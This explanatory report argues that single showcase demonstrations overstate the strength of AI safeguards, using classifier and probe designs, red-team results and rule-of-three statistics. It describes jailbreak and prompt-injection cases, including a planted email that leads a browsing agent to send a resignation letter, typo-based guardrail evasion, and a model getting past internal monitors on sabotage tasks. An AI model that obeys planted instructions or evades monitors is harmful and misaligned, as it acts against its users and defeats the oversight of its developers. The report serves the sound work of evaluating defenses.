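# Why single-example demonstrations overstate the strength of AI safeguards

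## What a safeguard is and what it means to call one robust

An AI safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Most of the systems this report covers are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer questions, write code and increasingly act for their users by browsing the web or running software. The training that lets a model help a chemistry student also gives it knowledge that could help a poisoner. Developers add safeguards to keep the model from helping the poisoner while still letting it help the student.

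The public often sees safeguards in demonstrations. Someone types a dangerous request, the system declines, and the audience concludes that the system is safe. This is a showcase example, a single case chosen by the presenter in which a safeguard works. Whether it proves anything about safety depends on what caused the refusal and what the presenter is claiming.

### The main kinds of safeguard

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI names three measures that developers commonly build around a model: refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that check the model's reasoning.

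Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned from general text, developers train it further on examples and human ratings that favor refusing harmful requests. This creates a tendency to refuse that is spread across the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, rather than a list of banned requests to look up. The tendency can therefore carry over to requests that nobody wrote down in advance, but it may not. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a family of attacks that exploit cases where it doesn't, using inputs unusual enough to fall outside the safety training but still ordinary enough for the model to understand.

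Filters, also called guardrails, sit outside the model. A typical filter is a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input filter scores the request, and an output filter scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it. The system blocks text that scores above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false refusals, in which the safeguard blocks harmless requests. For its model Claude Fable 5, the developer Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low enough to block some requests that its own staff considered benign. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", since a harmful request then has to look very clearly safe to get through.

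Monitors check a model's internal computation or the intermediate steps toward its answer. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe can turn these into a harm score by multiplying each by a learned weight and adding the results. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

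Another kind of monitor checks the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI runs classifiers over the reasoning and actions of its GPT-6 Astra model and stops tasks that look unauthorized. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

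### One harmful request, from start to finish

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system built to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their description is detailed enough to trace a request through the system. Suppose a user asks how to make a chemical weapon.

As the model processes the request and writes a reply, the probe computes a score from the activations at each token. The system smooths this score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the smoothed score stays low, the user gets whatever the model writes, which may well be a refusal because of refusal training. If the score crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, adapted from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores the question and answer together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system blocks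 the reply if this total is high enough.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe escalated, which is why the probe can be set to escalate on weak evidence.

What the user sees after a block depends on the product. With Fable 5, the system reroutes a blocked biology request to a less capable model, which answers instead (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic also analyzes patterns of misuse afterwards, so a request that got through can still have consequences for the account.

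An audience watching a demonstration sees only a request and a refusal, not which safeguard caused the refusal. If the presenter is demonstrating a new filter, the refusal may have come from the model's earlier refusal training, and the filter may never have fired. Only the system's logs, or a second run with the filter switched off, would show which it was.

### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

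A harmless example can illustrate most of the terms. A school sets up a mathematics tutoring chatbot that gives hints but must never give final answers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. For example, a pupil might ask the tutor for a short play in which one character reads out the answer to question 7. If the tutor writes the play and includes the answer, the pupil has jailbroken it.

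In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model against its user's wishes. For example, a pupil might ask the tutor to summarize a page about fractions in which the page's owner has hidden a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand of calculator. If the attack works, the pupil gets an advertisement. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which leaves the model no reliable way to treat the hidden line as mere content.

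A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For the tutor, the attacker might be a pupil who wants final answers, has not seen the teacher's settings, can only type into the chat window and has one evening. If the pupil had a month, or the teacher's password, the threat model would change and the school would need a different test.

Attackers can have different levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect everything, including the model's parameters, as a pupil could with a full copy of the tutor on a laptop. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token or only the finished text, which is all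 the pupil at the chat window sees.

How much an attacker knows about the defense is separate from how much access they have to the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses written mainly with image classifiers in mind, advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, keeping the key secret but assuming that everyone knows how the cipher works. A tutor that is safe only until pupils hear about its word filter will not stay safe for long, because they will soon find out about it.

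A static test set is a fixed list of attack prompts written before the defense being tested and without regard to it. For example, the school could collect 200 tricks that worked on last year's tutor and try them on this year's. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense it faces. A pupil makes an adaptive attack if they notice that the tutor withholds every reply containing a numeral and so ask for the answer spelled out in words. The difference is large in practice. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

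That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack is judged to have succeeded. If the pupil tries to get 50 homework answers and a teacher judges that the tutor gave away 6, the ASR is 12%, though another teacher might judge the same replies differently and get a different rate.

### What a robustness claim commits its author to

Calling a safeguard robust, in the strict sense, means claiming that every attack the threat model allows will fail. One successful attack disproves the claim. Showing that an attack fails confirms only one case out of many, since the allowed attacks on a chat system include every message, and every sequence of messages, that the attacker could type within the budget. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no successful attack exists.

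The weaker form allows failures up to a stated share, and here it matters a good deal what the share is a share of. Carlini and colleagues give a standard definition for image classifiers, which first finds the worst input the attacker may use on each test item and only then averages over the items. Carried over to harmful requests, with s(g, a) equal to 1 if attack a achieves harmful goal g and 0 if it does not, the claim becomes:

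average over goals g of [ maximum over attacks a in A of s(g, a) ] ≤ p

The worst-case share uses the most effective trick for each question, then averages over the questions. Using the same trick for every question can give a much lower figure. Suppose ten tricks work on the tutor, each on a different 5 of the 50 homework questions. Each trick has an ASR of 10%, which sounds tolerable, but a pupil who knows all ten can get all 50 answers, so the worst-case share is 100%.

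A claim of this weaker form allows for some successful attacks, so one success does not normally refute it. One blocked attack barely supports it either. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Anyone who wanted an example of Sol refusing could have chosen from more than half the set, and a screenshot of that refusal would look just like one of Astra refusing.

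Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker, however, searches for an input that fails instead of picking inputs at random.

All of this depends on a written threat model. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false, because the defender can dismiss every successful attack as the wrong sort, or a critic can count an attacker who rewrites the model's parameters. An attack outside the written threat model does not refute the claim, but it may still be worth knowing about, since real attackers are not bound by it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also starts with this step, saying that a developer should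 turn a rule for users ("you may not use the model for cyberattacks") into a requirement on the safeguards ("they must prevent users from doing so"), ideally with the expected attackers and the assumptions stated.

Not all leading developers defend the strict form. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The remaining claims are narrower and need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend about 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts on the system traced above. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works across a whole domain. To qualify, the same attack had to draw answers to all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one, but one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight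 questions. The test therefore refutes the claim that nothing harmful gets through, even though it supports the narrower claim that these testers found no universal jailbreak.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Against an earlier version of the system, participants in Anthropic's paid testing program likewise found no attack that met the full standard, but expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, and it rightly calls such a finding "not a certificate of safety", since the finding covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

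### What a demonstration does establish

A demonstration proves only that a safeguard works in at least one case. One blocked request shows that the system has a safeguard, that it runs, and that it can block that input. This is useful to know because filters get misconfigured, and an engineer who has just installed one should check that it blocks an obvious case.

A safeguard that blocks a weapons question may still be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries deliberately blocked while it worked on a finer-grained classifier. In a demonstration, that safeguard would have blocked a dangerous biology question, but it would very probably have blocked a question from a school textbook too.

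A single example can also illustrate a mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues use examples this way to explain why their newer classifier scores the question and answer together. An answer written in code words looks innocent until it is read with the question that set up the code. One case is enough for a reader to understand this idea, but they ran tests to measure how often the classifier catches such answers.

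The most rigorous use is regression testing, which means rerunning old failures to make sure that a fix still holds. OpenAI checks that the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods remain blocked. Here the individual case is the whole point, because the claim is about that case. Even so, one run may not be enough. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and stated that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is a rate, for a single technique. (The report is also a reminder that one successful jailbreak can mislead as well. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, partly because weaker models could do the same things.)

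Showing that a safeguard is robust takes much more than one blocked request. Testers have to choose their cases by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, and disclose that rule. They need enough trials to support the failure rate they claim, and they have to let the attacker try again after a refusal. The attacker has to know how the defense works and design attacks to get around it. Whoever judges the responses needs a standard for success that others could apply. If several safeguards protect the same model, testers need to measure how they perform together and what resources an attacker would need to get past them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, developed rules for much of this on image classifiers before chatbots were common, and claims about safeguards should have to meet them too.

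## How safeguards are tested and presented, and what a chosen example proves

When a leading AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a short launch post for customers and journalists and, on the same day, a long technical report called a system card. The system card describes what the model can do, what could go wrong and how the company tested for it. The card for Claude Fable 5 is more than 300 pages long. Few people will read all of it, so the public's impression of a safeguard depends heavily on which results the company includes in the launch post.

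### How companies test before a release

The easiest way to test safeguards is to run the model on a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes results on banks of harmful and harmless prompts. Anthropic refreshed one bank but otherwise kept the suite largely the same as for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed prompts make it easy to compare models, but developers also have plenty of time to get used to them.

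Red-teaming takes more work because somebody has to look for attacks that succeed. Some of this search is now automated. Anthropic built an attacking program around a version of its Opus 4.7 model that lacked the usual refusals. The program had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

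Anthropic also brought in outside firms, which mostly attacked a copy of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. The firms 10a Labs and ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks they tried. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. If Anthropic had brought in only 10a Labs and ALICE, its report would have made the same safeguards look stronger.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed these programs as of August 2026 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programs. Gleave has a professional interest in the subject because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

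OpenAI and Anthropic require anyone reporting a jailbreak that draws out help with biological or chemical weapons to join a closed bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission by a rubric the researcher can't see. Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak could help attackers before the company fixes it, but Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The public therefore learns the results only if the company publishes them. As with a showcase example, the presenter chooses what the public sees, but here the choice is among whole tests instead of single prompts. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

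Governments also test models, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have given them access before launch, but developers still have a lot of control over what the institutes see. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Any safeguard problems the institute found later could be fixed only after launch.

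### The Fable 5 launch post

The cybersecurity section of Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives impressive evidence for the model's safeguards. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking benchmarks. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside organizations had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

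I see no reason to doubt any of these statements, but the system card contains details that make them weaker evidence than they seem.

The 1,000 hours, which Anthropic estimates from about 100,000 attempts, were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A separate private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants in the public contest found two narrower jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and says they lower its confidence in the results.

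Within a few hours, the UK institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-message questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to some multi-step tasks, though not reliably to long ones. Yet the unnamed partner, which tested the same final launch version of the safeguards, had reported zero compliance with single-message requests. The most likely explanation is that the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, while the institute's testers developed their own. The launch post included the partner's result but not the institute's working single-message jailbreak. Neither document gives the number of requests the partner tested.

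The benchmark tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. They show that the classifiers recognize undisguised hacking, but not that they withstand evasion. Even without evasion, on one benchmark, ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs only after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the caveats, but others tend to omit caveats when they repeat a result. SecurityWeek, for example, reported that independent red-teaming had found no critical bypasses, "underscoring the robustness of the safeguards".

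### The Atlas demonstration

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for prompt injections that could hijack this agent. OpenAI trained a language model as an automated attacker, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before finalizing it.

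OpenAI illustrated this with one attack. The attacker plants an email containing hidden instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI used the attack to harden Atlas, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the updated agent notices the injection and asks the user what to do.

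This demonstration is an excellent explanation of prompt injection, but it is very weak evidence that the updated agent is robust, because OpenAI had already used this attack to improve the agent's defenses. OpenAI did not report how many attacks its automated attacker had found, or how often they worked before and after the update. It also gave no results for attacks left out of the training, and did not report how often the updated agent stops over harmless emails. OpenAI said that it was sharing the demonstration to help people understand such attacks, and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But it also said that its approach improves the model's robustness, and gave no number to support that claim.

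### OpenAI's work with the UK and US institutes

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more informative, mainly because it includes failures. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two security vulnerabilities. The team at first thought these were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

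The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI gave the testers much more access than an ordinary attacker would have: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after the testers attacked them, and the testers then attacked again.

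This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation in certain product configurations, and had little to do with how well a classifier could recognize a dangerous question. A demonstration in the ordinary chat window could easily have missed them.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. But this also implies that universal attacks still existed. And because OpenAI had turned off the bans, the test did not show whether they would have stopped a real attacker in time.

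In its account, OpenAI gives no success rate for attacks on the biological safeguards, before or after the improvements, and no number of universal jailbreaks. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing but refers readers to its system cards for details. A reader can conclude that the testers found real flaws and that OpenAI fixed many of them, but can't tell how much the safeguards still needed to improve.

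### Release decisions now depend on these tests

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's disclosure that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that they were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. In the quoted passage, Amodei does not say what the standard was or how far short the classifiers fell.

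Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The release pause is more relevant here because it shows a company holding back finished products over the quality of its safeguards.

A single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict an AI model. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the government imposed export controls on it after learning of a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone for almost three weeks, until July 1.

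### How much a chosen example is worth

A little probability shows how weak a showcase example is. Let q be the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks. A presenter tries m attacks, drawn at random, and shows the audience one that the safeguard blocked. The presenter has nothing to show only if all m attacks get through, which happens with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of having a showcase example is therefore:

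1 − (1 − q)^m

If a poor safeguard blocks only 10% of attacks and the presenter tries 20, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The presenter therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one blocked attack to show.

A near-perfect safeguard would give the presenter an example practically every time, so the example is only 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as likely to appear with a near-perfect safeguard as with the poor one. Someone who initially thought the two safeguards equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the near-perfect one from 50% to 53%.

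Now suppose the presenter must name one attack before running any, and show the result either way. The poor safeguard would pass this test only 10% of the time, so a pass favors the near-perfect safeguard by about 10 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 91% confident that the safeguard is the near-perfect one. The audience learns far more from this one attempt than from an example chosen out of 20.

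Even an example fixed in advance does little to distinguish a good safeguard from an excellent one. A safeguard that blocks every attack would always pass the test, and one that blocks 90% of attacks would pass 90% of the time, so a pass favors the first by a ratio of only 1/0.9, or 1.11 to 1. This is the comparison that usually matters, since few developers would launch a filter that misses nine attacks in ten. A safeguard that lets through one attack in ten could still be a serious problem if attackers can keep trying.

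| What the audience sees | Chance if the safeguard blocks nearly everything | Chance if it blocks 90% | Chance if it blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked attack, chosen after 20 tries | about 100% | about 100% | 88% |
| One blocked attack, fixed in advance | about 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 blocked attacks out of 20, fixed in advance | about 100% | 12% | practically 0% |

A presenter who picks one of the twenty attempts to show discards nearly all the information in them. As the last row shows, the full set is enough to rule out the poor safeguard and to favor the near-perfect one over the 90% one by about 8 to 1.

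The formula assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the 20 attacks are all variations on one trick, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the poor safeguard's chance of producing an example will be between 10% and 88%. In practice, presenters choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random. They know what the safeguard is supposed to catch and can type in a blunt request of that kind. The chance of a block is then close to 100%, even for a safeguard that would stop almost no real attacker.

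This can happen without dishonesty. Someone preparing a talk tries a few prompts and keeps the one that makes the point most clearly. The same can happen across a company if ten teams build safeguards and only the teams with a working demonstration present. In either case, the audience would need to know about the discarded attempts.

Critics can select examples too. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks and a critic tries 300 of them, the critic has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A screenshot of that attack disproves the claim that nothing gets through, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard fails on 1% of attacks or on half of them. A government deciding whether to suspend a model would want to know that rate.

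### Tuning to the test

A static test set can also overstate a safeguard's strength, even though it replaces one example with hundreds and the developer has to report the overall score. If the list is public, the developer can choose or train the safeguard to fit it. In the extreme case, the school with its list of 200 old tricks could program the tutor to reject those exact messages. The tutor would score 100% on the list, but a pupil could get past it by changing a word.

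Milder forms of selection are harder to notice. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which would block 80% of attacks in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 prompts. Some versions will score higher than others by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% on average. The developer can then truthfully report 87% for a filter that is no better than the other 19. If the developer tested that filter again on new prompts, it would score about 80%.

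Training can have a larger effect. Test prompts or close copies of them may end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the internet, where public test sets are available.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for this problem in ten guardrail models that anyone can download. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including the standard benchmark JailbreakBench and jailbreaks posted online. The other 145 were new, and many phrased a harmful request in the language of business or research. Each model classified each prompt once as harmful or harmless. Young then compared the share of public and new prompts that each model classified correctly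 (its accuracy).

All nine models with published figures for both sets did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best public score and the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young takes the drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination.

Part of the gap comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. By Young's totals, the public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A filter that called everything harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points without any overfitting. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's drop is estimated to come from this difference, assuming that its accuracy on each type of prompt was the same in both sets.

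| Guardrail model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
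| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix accounts for nearly the whole drop in LlamaGuard-3-8B, but very little of the drop in the three models with the best public scores (Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model). Their drops are also far larger than the margin of error, which Young puts at about 8 points for the new prompts, so neither the mix nor chance explains most of their decline.

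It is harder to say whether it was overfitting. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, in styles expected to succeed, so they may be harder than the public ones. Some are also debatable as attacks. One example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), and a sensible filter might well let that through. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. A cleaner test would have used new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

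Young also recommends ranking guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy drops, which seems like a mistake. The small Granite model ranks first by that measure, but it classified only about half the prompts correctly in either set. Random guessing would be about as accurate and would show no drop. In more than a tenth of cases, this model and NVIDIA's each wrote a substantive answer instead of classifying the prompt, sometimes producing the content they were supposed to block.

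Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, avoided some of these difficulties by keeping the requests the same and changing only how they were written. They ran 15 models on a public list of 100 plainly unsafe prompts, then on versions of the same prompts with typing errors. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guardrail at the time, missed 1% of the originals. It missed between 6% and 13% with any single type of typing error, and 20% when the researchers counted the most effective type for each prompt. Because the topic and the harm stayed the same, a different mix of requests or harder subject matter can't explain the increase.

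The study also included a control set of 100 harmless prompts. Typing errors in the unsafe prompts seemed to have almost no effect on IBM's Granite Guardian models, but these models were also often more likely to flag harmless prompts that contained typing errors. At least part of their apparent robustness came from treating odd spelling as a sign of danger, which would mean more false refusals for people who type badly. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed this problem and made the models look more robust than they were.

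The two studies show how much a filter's score depends on which prompts the tester picks. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99% of the unsafe prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's original list but only 22% of the harmful prompts in Young's collection. The studies set up the model differently, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference. Still, someone selling a product built on this filter could cite a published paper for the 99% figure.

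### The model that forgot Harry Potter

An episode from 2023 shows how a memorable example can suggest more than the evidence supports. Researchers had become interested in unlearning, which means training a model further to remove particular knowledge. Unlearning is a very appealing safeguard because a model with no knowledge of how to make weapons can't provide instructions, however clever the jailbreak.

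In October 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which they tried to make a small open model, Llama 2 7B, forget the Harry Potter books. The further training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. The paper set the answers of the original and retrained models side by side. When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the retrained model named a talking cat and a dragon. When asked who Harry Potter was, the retrained model described a British actor, writer and director.

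Besides these examples, Eldan and Russinovich used about 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books and scored how familiar the model's completions seemed. They also checked that its general abilities had barely changed. They released the model and invited others to look for knowledge they had missed.

In 2024 Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo and colleagues took up the invitation with *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, which put the same model through a wider range of tests. The unlearning held up well on the original familiarity measure, but the researchers could reliably extract more knowledge of the books by prompting the model in other ways. The retrained model did about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about Harry Potter, and its internal activations still contained a comparable amount of information about the books. The training had also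 damaged its knowledge of some related subjects. The model had mostly learned to stop writing about Harry Potter in response to the sort of prompt its makers had tried.

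## How many trials a claim of robustness needs

Eldan and Russinovich used about 300 prompts to check that their model had forgotten Harry Potter. The check misled them because of the kind of prompts they used. Even well-chosen prompts can mislead if there are too few of them, because a weak safeguard can pass a short test by luck.

To see how much luck matters, assume for now that a tester can draw attacks independently and at random from all the relevant attacks. For example, a company might log a month of attempts to jailbreak its chatbot, and a tester might replay a random sample of them against a new filter. The filter's failure rate, p, is the share of all the logged attacks that would get past it.

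### When every attack fails

If a filter fails against each random attack with probability p, it blocks n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A filter that fails 5% of the time would block ten in a row about 60% of the time, so ten blocked attacks are little evidence against a 5% failure rate.

By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one that satisfies:

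(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it has an approximation simple enough to work out in one's head. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attacks tested, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
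|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | useless (300%) |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row is the best case for a single-example demonstration, in which the attack is drawn at random and the result is reported whether or not the safeguard holds. Even then, one blocked attack rules out only failure rates above 95%.

A tester can also start from a target failure rate p and calculate how many attacks to run. For 95% confidence, the number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. Supporting a claim that the filter fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 attacks with no failures. A 1% claim takes 299, a 0.1% claim takes 2,995 and a 0.01% claim takes 29,956. For 99% confidence, the approximation becomes 4.6/p.

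Anthropic didn't say how many requests its unnamed partner tried on Fable 5, and the number matters. If the model complied with none of 50 requests, its failure rate could still be as high as nearly 6%, compared with only 0.1% if it complied with none of 3,000.

### What the bound means

Doctors had this problem long before AI developers did. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a well-known example from 1983. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, while a new dye had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new dye's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the trial was far too small to show which dye was safer. Drug companies still use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their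 trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it.

The probability that the new dye's risk is below 1.8% depends on what one believed about the dye before the trial as well as on the data, so the bound alone does not make that probability 95%. Bayesian statisticians express such beliefs as a prior, a probability for each possible value of the risk, and then update it with the data. If every risk from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at first, the Bayesian upper limit is 3/(n + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. But nobody would seriously expect a new dye to harm more than half of patients. Winkler and colleagues also tried a prior based on the old dye's record, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. With the same 167 patients, the upper limit fell from 1.8% to 0.11%.

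A safeguard developer could use an optimistic prior in the same way to get an impressive figure from a small test. That prior would be hard to justify, given that Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the published defenses they attacked. Anyone who reports a Bayesian figure for a safeguard should state the prior, so that readers can see how much of the confidence came from the test.

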